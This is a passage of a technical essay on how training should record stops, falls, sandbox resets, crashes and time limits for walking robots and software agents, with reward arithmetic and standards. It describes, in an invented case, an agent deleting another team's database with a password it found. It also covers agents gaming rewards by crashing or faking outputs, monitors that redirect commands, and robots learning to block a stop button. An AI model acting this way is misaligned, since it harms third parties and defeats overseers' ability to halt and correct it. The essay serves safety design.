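| Corrective | The same penalty for the harmful action whether or not anybody stopped it, and none for the stop | Argument |
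| Corrective | Truncation, with the stopped run kept in the data | Experiment for truncation (Pronovost and colleagues); argument and proof for keeping the run (El Mhamdi and colleagues) |
| External | Truncation without a penalty, keeping the steps before the stop | Experiment with time limits (Pardo and colleagues) |
| External | Deletion, if the stop had nothing to do with how the action would have turned out | Proof (El Mhamdi and colleagues) |
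| Unknown | Truncation without a penalty, and a place in the queue for human review | Argument |

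## Robots: falls, damage and emergency stops

Developers usually teach a robot to walk by rewarding it for staying upright. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) examined a standard set of simulated walkers. Each walker earns reward for moving forward and loses some for effort, needless collisions and joints pushed to their limits. It also gets a constant *survival bonus* at every time step until it falls, and for most of the walkers a fall ends the episode.

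The bonus has to be the right size. Reda and colleagues trained a two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then scored every version without counting the bonus. A bonus of 1 clearly worked best. With no bonus, the walker rarely discovered a gait and tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced but never took a step.

This is ordinary engineering and has little to do with self-preservation. A fall results from how the robot moves, and termination represents it accurately because a robot on the ground can't keep walking. The simulator has no operator, so the walker can collect the bonus for longer only by balancing better.

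On real hardware, an operator can stop a robot that is still standing, so a run can end without a fall. If the code gives the bonus for every step that the run continues, or gives a button press the same end-of-episode flag as a fall, the robot loses its future bonuses when it is stopped, just as it does when it falls. The bonus then also rewards staying switched on.

A bonus for posture can also penalize a robot for obeying a stop. Suppose the robot makes 50 decisions a second and earns 1 point at each one while its torso is above a certain height. An operator tells it to sit down because people are passing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the robot loses 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, of the value of walking on if it sits for two seconds. Developers can avoid this by suspending the bonus when a stop begins and truncating the episode there.

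### SafeFall

A reward for staying upright does not teach a robot how to fall, so in *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a separate policy for falling, using the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controlled joints. A small network, the fall predictor, monitors the robot's tilt, rotation and joint movements. The protective policy activates only when the predictor detects an unavoidable fall.

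To get training data, the researchers made a simulated robot fail. They ran its walking controller under one to three disturbances at a time, chosen from six causes of falls they had identified on hardware: sensor noise, pushes, slips, trips, delays, and errors in the robot's model of its own body. This produced 81,920 runs.

A stumble turns into a fall gradually, with no exact moment to label. Meng and colleagues labelled the first two-thirds of the time before impact as safe and the last fraction of a second as falling. They excluded the time in between from training, much as Sa and colleagues excluded the seconds before a takeover. With the last 200 milliseconds labelled as falling, their fall predictor gave 0.41 seconds of warning and misclassified 0.06% of stable states. When they kept the ambiguous part and labelled it safe, the warning shrank to 0.18 seconds and the error rate rose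 to 0.35%.

The predictor runs 50 times a second, so even with an error rate of 0.06%, a walking robot would throw itself to the ground about every 33 seconds if the errors were spread evenly. The errors probably cluster in the violent stumbles that fill this data set, and the real robot had no false alarms in the push tests. Still, a team should measure false alarms per hour of ordinary work before relying on such a predictor.

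Once active, the protective policy replaces the walking controller. The main part of its reward is a penalty for contact forces:

average of wᵢ · max(0, Fᵢ − mᵢg) over the parts in contact + 0.3 × the largest of these terms

Fᵢ is the force on body part i, mᵢg is the part's own weight, and wᵢ reflects how fragile and expensive the part is. The factor wᵢ is 1,000 for the most vulnerable parts, such as the head and hands, 1 for the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows, so the same force counts 2,000 times as much on the head as on the torso. Other terms penalise jerky movement and overloaded joints and motors.

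Meng and colleagues compared the policy with three simpler responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls. In damping mode, the motors resist movement without trying to hold a position.

| Response to the fall | Peak joint torque (N·m) | Peak contact force (N) | Contact with protected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 613 | 4,036 | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 402 | 3,132 | 82% |
| Damping mode | 304 | 3,138 | 56% |
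| SafeFall | 132 | 1,279 | 0.7% |

The abstract reports that SafeFall cuts peak torque by 78% and peak contact force by 68%. Those figures come from simulation, and the baseline is a robot that keeps trying to walk. Compared with damping mode, a more realistic alternative, the reductions are 57% and 59%. On the real robot, the researchers measured peak impulse, which was 22% lower than in damping mode, reasonably close to the 18% reduction in simulation.

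SafeFall works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground. It would not have protected the robot at the top of the staircase, and Meng and colleagues note that stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage.

### A second falling policy with other priorities

Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) trained a falling policy for the same robot in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward penalises the speed of the body, contact forces, joints that hit their end stops, and excessive torque. It adds an extra penalty for forces on the head, torso and pelvis. The robot learned to bend its arms into a triangle that braces the upper body, and to spread its legs to lower its centre of mass.

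An earlier version of the reward function directly rewarded the robot for bracing with its arms. The robot learned to push straight arms against the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints. The final version specifies the damage to avoid, and the robot learns its posture through training.

The researchers tested the policy in 162 simulated configurations, pushing a standing or walking robot or disabling one of its motors. The policy produced the lowest contact forces and the lowest *motion energy*, the kinetic energy of the body parts, but the robot's joints hit their end stops slightly harder than when it held its initial pose. Applying no torque, which is roughly what happens when somebody cuts the power, was the worst response on all three measures. Shi and colleagues also demonstrated the policy on a real robot, but without a predictor; the team switched to the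 falling policy while one researcher pushed the robot.

The two projects protect different parts of the robot. SafeFall uses the torso as a shell to land on and turns the hands away from the ground. The policy of Shi and colleagues spares the torso and lets the wrists take more of the force. A robot with delicate hands probably needs the first approach, and one with electronics behind a thin chest panel probably needs the second. Each team therefore has to set the damage weights for its own robot.

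Neither reward includes a term for people, and neither policy receives camera images. Shi and colleagues mention damage to surrounding objects as one reason to study falls, but leave sensing those objects to future work.

### What a narrow module buys

Both projects confine self-protection to a module that acts only during a fall, which gives it little opportunity to resist an operator. SafeFall's protective policy controls the robot for well under a second before impact, and its sensors cannot detect who is holding a stop button. The policy's training episodes all last 40 steps, so it can't get more reward by prolonging an episode. SafeFall's damage penalties are not used to train the task policy, so they don't teach it to protect the robot at the expense of its work.

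A separate module is also easier to test and reuse. Meng and colleagues combined the protective policy with a walking controller that had a very different gait. They had to retrain the predictor but not the policy, which halved peak contact force compared with damping mode.

The switch between controllers is a weak point in this arrangement. If an operator presses stop and the robot begins to tip over, the predictor detects a fall and gives the protective policy control of the motors. A learned policy is then moving the robot after somebody told it to stop. That may be the best outcome, but the team should decide on it in advance. A sensible rule would give the protective policy a fixed time to lower the robot to the ground, after which the power goes off.

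Softer falls can also encourage risk-taking. Meng and colleagues present this as an advantage, because researchers can try more aggressive movements without destroying their robots. But suppose a task policy is trained with the module in place and penalized for damage. If the module reduces the penalty for a fall from 1.0 to 0.2, a shortcut with a 10% chance of a fall becomes worthwhile when it gains more than 0.02, instead of more than 0.1. That is fine in an empty laboratory, but in a corridor the shortcut also puts bystanders at risk, and the module does not reduce that risk.

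### Why cutting the power is dangerous

Engineers call the immediate removal of power a *category 0* stop. It suits an arm bolted to the floor, but a balancing robot needs power to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that cutting power to a walking humanoid leaves it unable to catch itself or descend under control. The resulting fall can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop, for instance if the robot lands on the person the operator wanted to protect.

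Tech Briefs (2025) reported that Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the robot maker Agility Robotics, said at a 2025 trade show that humanoids lacked even a basic red button to stop them. Agility's earlier robots worked behind barriers. The company designed a new model, Digit 5, to detect people nearby and stop or sit down to avoid a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The article adds that legged humanoids remain a bigger risk around people than similar wheeled robots.

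Freezing in place is not always safe for a robot. A Chinese standard requires a humanoid to enter a safe state after a failure, for example by freezing or slowly lowering its arms (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). A robot with both feet planted can do that, but one that freezes mid-stride may topple. In the SafeFall tests, robots that held a fixed pose as they fell hit the ground with about two and a half times the peak force of those using the protective policy.

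A controlled stop must therefore account for what the robot is doing when somebody presses the button. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) treats this as a *reach-avoid problem*, in which the robot must reach a set of safe states without passing through dangerous ones. A learned policy carries out the stop, while separate networks estimate whether it can succeed from the robot's current state. One of these networks is trained on the outcomes of earlier attempts. If a safe stop looks infeasible, the robot switches to damping. A falling policy like SafeFall's might be a better fallback, given how much harder the robot hit the ground in damping mode.

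Such a stop needs to keep the motors and the balance controller powered until the robot is at rest, and then cut the power. Engineers call this a *category 1* stop. The button should also take control away from the task policy immediately, whatever action that policy selects. Otherwise, whether the robot stops would depend on what the task policy had learned about stops.

The log should mark when the emergency stop is pressed and attribute everything after that to the stop controller. If the robot falls while stopping, training should not count the fall against the task policy's last action.

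### The draft standard ISO 25785-1

No published ISO standard yet covers these robots in factories. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the existing one for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of robots moving around, and the one for service robots does not apply to industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO lists it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means the committee's members have begun to review it. In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported that the standard had no publication date. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so manufacturers will probably have to show that their humanoids are safe before the standard is published.

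The draft covers industrial mobile robots with *actively controlled stability*, meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have legs, wheels or another means of travel. An industrial environment is a workplace that excludes the public or restricts public access, so the draft would not cover the robot that hit a child in a shopping mall. It also would not cover household robots, exoskeletons, or machines whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. A second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into particular applications.

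Test methods are also missing. A study group at the engineering association IEEE called for new ways to test stability and fall behaviour, according to Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards*. Until such tests exist, buyers will find it hard to compare one maker's controlled stop with another's.

### When a soft landing endangers someone

The falling policies never have to weigh damage against injury, because they have no information about people. A robot with cameras might have to. Suppose it is about to fall and can choose between two ways of landing:

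| | Hard fall | Soft fall |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the robot | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Chance of striking a person | 0 | 5% |
| Weight given to a strike | 10 | 10 |
| Weighted sum | 1.0 | 0.2 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.7 |

A robot that minimises the weighted sum takes the soft fall. Adding a hard constraint against striking people rules out the soft fall, so the robot takes the hard fall and breaks something.

The weighted sum always gives an answer, even when every option carries some risk, and it does not sacrifice an expensive robot to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a bruise. It also requires the developer to state the trade-off openly. Here, 20 soft falls would save as much damage as 16 hard falls cause, and would injure one person on average. Few companies would agree to that if they saw it written down, and any weight above 16 would reverse the choice.

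But a higher weight on injury is not enough, because the robot's decision also depends on the price of its parts. With the weight at 10, the robot accepts up to an 8% chance of hitting someone to avoid the hard fall. If the team later fits a more expensive head and raises the penalty for a hard fall to 3.0, the robot will accept up to a 28% chance, even though nobody has reconsidered how much an injury should count. If a term for harm to people were added to SafeFall's reward, it would have to be weighed against a factor of 1,000 on the robot's own head.

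The two kinds of harm are easy to merge without noticing. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines physical safety as covering harm to humans, the robot, objects and the environment. That scope is reasonable for a research survey, but a developer who turned the definition into a single reward term would get a weighted sum of all four harms.

A hard constraint does not change with repair costs, and an inspector can check it. Some of China's first national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect in April 2027, use such limits. One recommends that a robot approaching people move no faster than 0.5 metres per second, according to the Beijing Daily article *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026).

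A fall in an occupied room always carries some risk of hitting someone, so a limit of zero would rule out every option. The developer has to choose a higher limit, such as 1%, and the robot will then give no weight to a 0.9% risk. The robot also has to land somehow, and if a hard fall has a 2% chance of hitting someone and a soft fall has a 5% chance, both exceed the limit. The limit then provides no way to choose between them.

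A better design considers the risk to people before damage to the robot. The robot first discards every option whose chance of hitting a person is above the threshold, then chooses the least damaging of the rest. If every option is above the threshold, it takes the one least likely to hit a person, whatever the damage. This fits what the robot should learn from the two kinds of stop, which is to minimise damage and to treat the risk of injury as a limit on what it may do. This design will wreck more robots than a weighted sum of damage and injury risk would, but that loss falls on the owner, who chose to put the robot there.

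Either design needs an estimate of the 5%, and the robot would have to produce it in the 0.4 seconds or so between the warning and the impact. Avoiding the choice is safer, for example by keeping the robot far enough from people that it cannot reach them when it falls. IEEE Spectrum's *Airbags could protect humanoid robots from catastrophic falls* describes a hardware option that can also help. If an airbag cut the damage from the hard fall to 0.5, even a robot using the weighted sum would choose that fall.

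### The emergency reset in HiL-ResRL

*HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method for robot arms that shows how unclear the record of a stop can be. The method starts with a policy learned from demonstrations and leaves it unchanged. A second, smaller policy learns to add corrections to the first policy's actions while a human operator watches and sometimes steers. The reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. After 40 to 90 minutes of training, success rates on three industrial tasks rose from between 50% and 80% to over 90%.

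If the arm gets into a dangerous state or a deadlock that steering can't fix, the operator sends a failure signal and the environment resets. Liu and colleagues say this protects the hardware and keeps the policy from learning from hazardous states. However, their published algorithm stores every step in the training data and doesn't remove the steps before a reset. They also use the operator's success and failure labels to decide when a task has ended, but the printed formula for the update target doesn't treat the end of an episode differently.

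These descriptions imply different lessons. Suppose the learner expects a value of 0.8 in the situation just before the reset, and γ is 0.99. Leaving aside a small bonus for varied actions, the possible outcomes are:

| Treatment of the reset | Target for the last step | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|
| The developers remove the step | None | Nothing from that step |
| Termination with a reward of 0 | 0 | To avoid whatever led to the reset |
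| Ordinary step with a reward of 0 | 0.99 × 0.8 ≈ 0.79 | Almost nothing |

Whether to record a stop as termination or truncation, and whether to add a penalty, depends on why the operator intervened. In a deadlock, termination is accurate because the arm would never have finished the task. If the arm was pressing a plug too hard against a socket, the stop was self-protective and calls for a penalty and truncation. If a colleague had reached into the workspace, the arm may have done nothing wrong before the hand appeared. The reset signal is the same in all these cases, so the operator needs a second input to record the reason.

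Liu and colleagues also counted automatic emergency stops, which occur when a joint reaches its limit or the force becomes too high. During an hour of training on the plug task, the arm stopped 15 times without human guidance and 2 times with it. This suggests that operators kept the arm within its limits, but it doesn't show how often the finished policy would trigger a stop when working alone.

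The experiments used an arm on a fixed base, which stays in place when it halts. A humanoid could fall, so the same rule would need a controlled stop between the failure signal and the reset. Otherwise, a fall caused by the stop could be recorded as the task policy's failure.

### Steps for a robot team

A team with a balancing robot can process its halts in this order:

1. Divide each record at the moment when the stop began, and mark which controller was running before and after it.
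2. Ask whether the robot's own action caused the danger and who or what was at risk, as in the table for labelling stops.
3. Send the record to the fall controller, the task policy or neither, using the table below.
4. Recreate the causes of real falls in simulation, as Meng and colleagues did, and train the fall controller there. A few dozen real falls are too few to train on directly, but they show which disturbances to simulate.
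5. Suspend the upright bonus for the whole of every commanded stop.

In the table, "task policy" includes the walking controller.

| Halt | Fall controller | Task policy |
|---|---|---|
| The robot loses its balance through its own movement | Yes, as a starting point for simulated falls | Yes, with a penalty for the risky step, and termination if the robot cannot go on |
| Somebody pushes the robot over | Yes | No penalty, though it can practise recovering from pushes |
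| An operator stops it before it jams or damages its hand | No | Yes, with a penalty and truncation |
| An operator stops it because its arm may hit someone | No | Yes, with a block on the movement, truncation, and no penalty for the stop |
| The robot falls towards a person | Yes, as a limit on where it may land | Yes, if it had moved too close |
| The robot falls because a stop cut its power | No | No |
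| Maintenance, rain or the end of a shift | No | No, though the steps before the stop remain usable |

A fall caused by a power cut stays out of the training data for both policies, because neither could have changed the outcome with the motors off. The team should send the record of the fall to the engineers who design the emergency stop.

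## Software agents: sandbox resets, crashes and human interrupts

Developers can usually restore a stopped software agent's computer to an earlier state and start again within seconds, whereas somebody has to pick up or repair a stopped robot. Stops are therefore frequent for software agents, and most are automatic, for example when a server crashes or a run reaches its time limit. Occasionally a person halts an agent because it is about to damage something that belongs to somebody else. Training systems built to handle crashes and time limits tend to misclassify that kind of stop.

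### What a reset restores

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, where an agent can run commands without affecting the computer that hosts it. A *reset* returns the sandbox to an earlier state, either to begin a new attempt at a task or to undo part of the current one. A full reset has to restore three things:

- The files, including edited code, installed packages and temporary data.
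- The running processes, such as a Python session or a test server, with everything they hold in memory.
- The agent's own context, which is the text that records what it has done and seen so far.

In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) note that early agents, which worked only with text, could undo a step by cutting off the end of that text. A coding agent deletes files and installs packages, and editing its context does not undo those changes.

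Many resets are partial. Two widely used agent frameworks, SWE-agent and OpenHands, restore the code but not the running processes, according to Dong and colleagues. If an agent changes a setting in a configuration file and restarts a test server, the server loads the new setting. Resetting the files restores the old setting on disk, but the server keeps using the new one. If the agent then runs the tests, they pass, and the log shows passing results alongside a file that should fail. The agent's context can also stop matching the environment. If a reset removes a package but leaves the line saying that the agent installed it, the agent's next command fails, and the log shows what looks like the agent's mistake, although the reset caused it.

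DeltaBox saves the files and the process memory together, between two actions, and restores the files before it lets the processes continue. It copies only what has changed since the last save, which is about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the files per step. A rollback takes 1.9 milliseconds on average, compared with 425 milliseconds for E2B, an existing sandbox system. When full resets are this fast, developers have less reason to use partial ones.

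Faulty environments can badly distort training. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. Before the team isolated attempts from one another and replaced unhealthy servers, the agents stalled at about 47% of test tasks. Comparable training runs afterwards reached 73% to 74%. In the team's other experiments, the most damaging change to the training method lowered performance by 17.4 points.

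A reset restores only the sandbox. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang et al., 2026) leaves network access open in its training containers so that agents can install packages. An agent with network access and a password could send an email or change a remote database, and resetting the container would undo neither. A reset also destroys evidence, so developers should first save a copy of the sandbox after any stop they may want to investigate.

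### Separating the agent's failures from the machinery's

Developers now commonly train these agents with group-relative reinforcement learning. The agent attempts the same task several times from the same starting point, and the advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average. Training then makes everything the agent wrote in an attempt more likely if the attempt scored above average and less likely if it scored below. If a server crash ends an attempt and the developers score it as zero, the agent learns to avoid whatever it happened to be doing at the time.

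In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on code repair, terminal work, office tasks and building new software features. When an attempt exceeds its limit on time, steps or text, they grade what it has produced so far and give it 80% of the usual score. Office tasks that exceed a limit get zero, because they often do so through repeated or invalid commands. If the sandbox fails to start or a service breaks down, they exclude the attempt from both the group average and the update.

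It can be hard to tell whether the agent or the machinery caused a failure because, as Pu and colleagues point out, an agent that runs its own code can cause every kind of failure that the machinery can. They distinguish *agent-induced* endings from *exogenous* ones. If the agent writes an infinite loop or uses up its own memory, the attempt scores zero, like a wrong answer. If the server kills the process because a different attempt used up the memory, they remove the killed attempt before calculating the group average.

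People who label robot stops face much the same question. Pu and colleagues admit that their rule is a heuristic, and that they know of no way to make it exact when the agent's code runs among the environment's own processes. Blaming the server for a failure the agent caused removes a real failure from the group and makes the group look better than it was. If the agent is blamed for a server fault, training discourages behaviour that may have been fine. Pu and colleagues did not log how many attempts they removed, so nobody can tell how much the rule affected their results. Anyone who adopts the rule should log that number.

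The rule for a second agent, which repairs software, was cruder. It gave −0.2 for a crash, a timeout or a missing answer, and 0 for an answer that failed the tests. This gives the agent a reason to submit an answer, but can also penalise it for crashes it did not cause.

A stricter approach is to list the machine failures in advance. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model* for iCoder, a model that designs chips and writes code for graphics processors. An AI agent ran most of iCoder's development within rules written by people. Only failures on the list lead to a retry, and any other failure counts against the model's code. If the retry also produces no verdict, the attempt is marked −1, outside the normal reward range of 0 to 1, and training excludes the attempt from the group average and the update.

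With a closed list of excluded faults, developers will sometimes penalize the model for a fault that nobody thought to list, but the model has less opportunity to escape a bad score. If developers exclude every crash, an attempt that crashes its own server avoids the penalty that an ordinary failure would get. Training does not directly reinforce the crash, but it makes ordinary failures less likely without discouraging crashes.

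Yang and colleagues also found the opposite error. Some chip tests ended early without printing a failure message, and the system counted them as passes. It now requires an explicit report that the design passed.

Some automatic stops are clearly the agent's own doing. In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) train agents to answer questions by searching the web. At first, when an agent wrote a search command in an invalid format, the system returned an error message and let it continue. After about 40 training steps, a small model often began writing almost nothing but malformed commands. Zeng and colleagues now end the attempt at the first malformed command and penalise the agent. This is a self-protective stop, and the penalty is fairly safe because the agent can avoid the stop only by writing valid commands.

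### Eight attempts, one of which crashes

Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times. Four succeed and get a reward of 1, three fail and get 0, and one ends in a crash the agent did not cause. If the crash counts as 0, the group average is 4/8, or 0.5, and each success has an advantage of 0.5. If the developers exclude the crash, the average is 4/7, or about 0.57, and each success has an advantage of about 0.43.

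| Treatment of the crash | Group average | Each success | Each failure | Crashed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Excluded from the average and the update | 0.57 | +0.43 | −0.57 | No update |
| Scored as 0 in the average, excluded from the update | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | No update |
| Marked −1, with the marker mistaken for a reward | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −1.375 |

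Scoring the crash as 0 penalises the crashed attempt and also lowers the average, which makes each success look about 17% better than it was. Zhang and colleagues exclude infrastructure failures from the average for this reason. The exact numbers differ under their method, which compares each attempt with the average of the *other* attempts. Each success then gets an advantage of 0.57 with the crash scored as 0 and 0.50 with the crash excluded.

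Excluding the crash only from the update is a partial fix. The advantages of the other seven attempts then add up to +0.5 instead of zero, so training on balance reinforces what the agent did in them.

Yang and colleagues explain that replacing the missing score with the group average can distort the rest of the group's advantages. Many methods divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the invented score lowers that standard deviation. In this example, it would fall from 0.53 to 0.49, and the advantage of each success would rise from 0.80 to 0.87.

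### Runs cut off by a limit

Developers limit the time, the number of steps and the amount of text an agent can use in each attempt. These cutoffs are hard to classify, because the developer sets the limit but the agent's behaviour determines whether an attempt reaches it. For a robot, the training algorithm would treat such a stop as a truncation and add an estimate of the future reward. Group-relative methods usually have no network that estimates future reward, so developers need a substitute, and they disagree about which one works.

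One option is to mask the cut-off attempt, which means leaving it out of the update. Song and colleagues report that the developers of DeepSWE, an earlier coding agent, recommend giving such attempts zero reward and masking them, because this made training more stable. When Song and colleagues tried it, the average reward kept falling until training collapsed.

Early in training, about 20% of Song and colleagues' attempts reached a limit, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests without submitting its work. When they tested the code these attempts left behind, they found that 24.3% of the attempts had solved the problem. They now submit whatever code exists at the cutoff and give it half its normal score, and the reward rises steadily. Zhang and colleagues' 80% rule works similarly.

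*ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result from training a model to repair scientific simulation code. At first, attempts that were cut off scored zero and were included in the training update. The average reward rose, then fell below its starting point. The agent had learned to write less than a third as much text per turn, so it ran out of turns more often and scored more zeros.

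They then counted the cut-off attempts as zeros in the group average but masked them in the update. On 14 held-out tasks from a plasma simulation, the average reward rose from 0.36 to 0.86 after 30 training steps. The share of training attempts that reached a limit fell from 39.5% to 6.6%. Zeng and colleagues also keep cut-off attempts in the average and out of the update. In their training, this affects 10% to 15% of attempts.

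| Experiment | Reward for a cut-off attempt | Included in the update? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, masking | 0 | No | Collapse |
| Song and colleagues, forced submission | Half the normal score | Yes | Steady improvement |
| Geng and colleagues, no masking | 0 | Yes | Collapse |
| Geng and colleagues, masking | 0, counted in the average | No | Steady improvement |

Song and colleagues attribute their disagreement with DeepSWE to the starting model and the data. DeepSWE started reinforcement learning directly, on fairly easy tasks, while their own model, SWE-Master, first learned from long demonstrations and then trained on harder problems. ScienceIDE fits this explanation because its model had no such preparation and its instructions gave the file and line of each defect. The web-searching agents fit it less well, because they had learned from demonstrations designed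 to be long and Zeng and colleagues still adopted masking to make training more stable. But those agents had at most 8 turns per attempt, compared with 150 for SWE-Master.

The agents may also have reached their limits for different reasons. In SWE-Master, many had finished the work but failed to submit it. Masking removed those attempts, so training did not directly correct the failure to submit. In ScienceIDE, according to Geng and colleagues, the longest attempts were often at the hardest repairs, and penalizing everything the agent wrote in them discouraged that work. If this is right, a developer can choose a method by testing the unsubmitted work, as Song and colleagues did. If much of it is already correct, the agent needs a reason to submit; otherwise, masking makes more sense.

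The experiments cannot settle the question, because only Song and colleagues tried both masking and forced submission on the same model. Even in their comparison, forced submission changed both the reward and the update, so it is unclear which change helped. Song and colleagues also do not say whether the masked zeros still counted in the group average. This could matter, because keeping those zeros in gives completed attempts a higher advantage. Geng and colleagues' successful runs lasted only 30 steps, which may be too short to show a slower collapse.

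Developers can also reduce the number of cutoffs by telling the agent after every turn how many turns remain, as Song and colleagues do, so that it can submit in time. They can limit the effect of cutoffs by checking whether their system discards unfinished attempts without recording them. Zhang and colleagues drop all unfinished attempts whenever they load a new version of the model, which removes more long attempts than short ones and can bias the data as deleting stopped runs does.

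### A halt that protects someone else's data

The categories in these reports cover completed attempts, overruns and machine failures, but not a person or monitor stopping the agent because it is about to harm someone. This omission is understandable because people rarely watch individual training attempts. Users often interrupt agents in deployment, but Anthropic's data suggest that few of these interruptions are corrective, so a general category for human interrupts would not be enough to identify the corrective ones.

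In an invented case, a coding agent has to make a set of failing tests pass. The tests fail because a shared database server is full. The server also holds another team's databases, and the agent finds a password for the server in a configuration file. In one of eight attempts, the agent deletes one of the other team's databases to make room, and an engineer halts it before it deletes another. Of the other seven attempts, four pass the tests and three fail. Without the engineer, the halted attempt would probably have passed too and earned the full reward.

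Suppose also that one of the four successful attempts made room in the same way, by deleting a smaller database, and nobody noticed.

The engineer's halt shuts down the sandbox, which can look in the log like a dead server process. If the halt is filed as a crash, training excludes the attempt and the agent learns nothing from being stopped. The attempt with the unnoticed deletion gets an advantage of +0.43, so on balance training encourages deleting other people's databases. An automatic retry makes this worse because the reset restores the agent's sandbox but not the other team's database. The agent then finds free space on the server and may pass the tests with little work.

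If the halted attempt is filed as a plain failure, it gets a reward of 0 and an advantage of −0.5, the same as an attempt that failed the tests honestly. The unnoticed deletion gets +0.5, so the two roughly cancel out. The penalty also depends on how the other seven attempts went, even though the harm to the other team would be the same. If all seven had failed, the average reward would be 0 and the halted attempt would get no penalty. If all seven had succeeded, its advantage would be −0.875.

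Filing the attempt this way also penalizes everything the agent wrote, including the useful discovery that the server was full. If the agent announced the deletion before carrying it out, giving the engineer time to react, training now makes such announcements less likely. Under the rule that gives −0.2 for a missing answer, the halted attempt would score below a wrong answer, in effect penalizing the agent for being stopped.

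If the stop is **filed as corrective**, the log records the deletion command as the harmful action, the other team as the party at risk and the engineer as the person who intervened. The developer searches the other attempts for the same kind of command and finds the second deletion. The developer then removes both attempts from the group average and cancels the reward the second earned by deleting the database. This leaves three legitimate successes and three failures, which average 0.5. Each deletion command gets a fixed penalty, say −1, whether or not anyone halted the attempt, and the halt itself adds no penalty.

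| Filing | Deletion that the engineer halted | Deletion that nobody noticed | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | No update | +0.43 | Encourages deletion |
| Plain failure | −0.50 | +0.50 | Roughly none |
| Corrective stop | −1 on the command | −1 on the command | Discourages deletion |

The penalty should come with a block on the other team's databases that stays in place after training. This applies the encoding recommended earlier for corrective stops to group-relative training. The recommendation follows from the update rule, but none of the training reports above tested it on a halted agent.

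Yang and colleagues' experience with cheating by iCoder supports withdrawing the reward completely. iCoder sometimes wrote programs that produced the right output without doing the required computation. Any such program now gets 0, less than the 0.05 for code that does not compile. They rejected a smaller deduction because cheating would still have been worthwhile. They also found that the rule had to depend on the task, because a general ban on passing work to an existing software library rejected valid solutions to problems that allowed it. A general ban on deleting databases would have the same flaw, since an agent may need to delete test databases it created.

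Steps before the harmful command are sometimes worth labelling too. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by agents working in a computer terminal. The agent had made its decisive error by step 7 in half of the runs, but the first visible failure came only at around step 16. In the database case, the decisive error may have been using a password that nobody had given the agent for this job. If the developer labels only the deletion, the agent may learn to leave databases alone while still using any password it finds.

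### Redirecting and pausing

A monitor that checks commands before they run can intervene without ending the attempt. Zhao and colleagues trained two small language models, called HiSentinel, to inspect each command that a coding agent proposes. HiSentinel can *allow* the command. It can *redirect* the agent by withholding the command and explaining the problem, so that the agent proposes something else. It can also order a *hard-pause*, which suspends the agent until a person supplies missing information, permission or a preference. HiSentinel raised task completion by up to 14% on one coding benchmark and up to 10% on another.

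In the database case, a redirect is appropriate if the agent can free up space another way, such as by deleting its own temporary files. A pause is appropriate if the agent needs the space and only the other team knows whether it still uses the database.

A redirect creates a new problem for training because the agent may go on to pass the tests honestly and earn the full reward. Group-relative training then reinforces everything the agent wrote in that attempt, including the deletion command that the monitor withheld. The agent could learn to propose a deletion first and do the work properly after the warning. The developer should give the withheld command no credit for what followed, as Teegavarapu and colleagues did for the steps before a takeover. The developer should also penalize the command as much as a deletion that went through.

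After a pause, the label depends on the person's answer. If the other team replies that it no longer needs the database, the deletion was acceptable and should carry no penalty. The time limit also has to exclude the time the agent spends waiting. Otherwise a slow reply could cause a timeout, and the agent would lose half its score for asking under a rule like Song and colleagues', which would teach it to ask less often.

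HiSentinel is not designed to catch corrective cases. Zhao and colleagues define "allow" as the right choice when there is too little evidence that stepping in would help the agent complete its task. Deleting the other team's database helps the agent complete its task, so by this standard the monitor should allow it.

The training data reflect the same goal. GPT-5.5 labelled the commands using human-written guidelines, and human reviewers rejected 25.3% of the interventions it suggested. Real cases that called for a pause were so rare that Zhao and colleagues added examples in which an agent had asked its user a question. On a separate test of classifying agents' runs as safe or unsafe, the two models had balanced accuracies of 65% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. A monitor meant to protect other people's data could use the same three responses, but it would need training examples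 labelled by who could be harmed.

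## Teaching a system to accept being stopped

An AI system should learn two things from every corrective stop. When an operator halts a robot because its arm is swinging towards a passer-by, the robot should learn that the swing was wrong and that the operator was entitled to halt it. Labels and penalties teach the first lesson, but a robot can learn to keep its arm in and still block the stop button when somebody reaches for it. Another robot might learn only the second lesson, halting at every press but swinging its arm again the next day.

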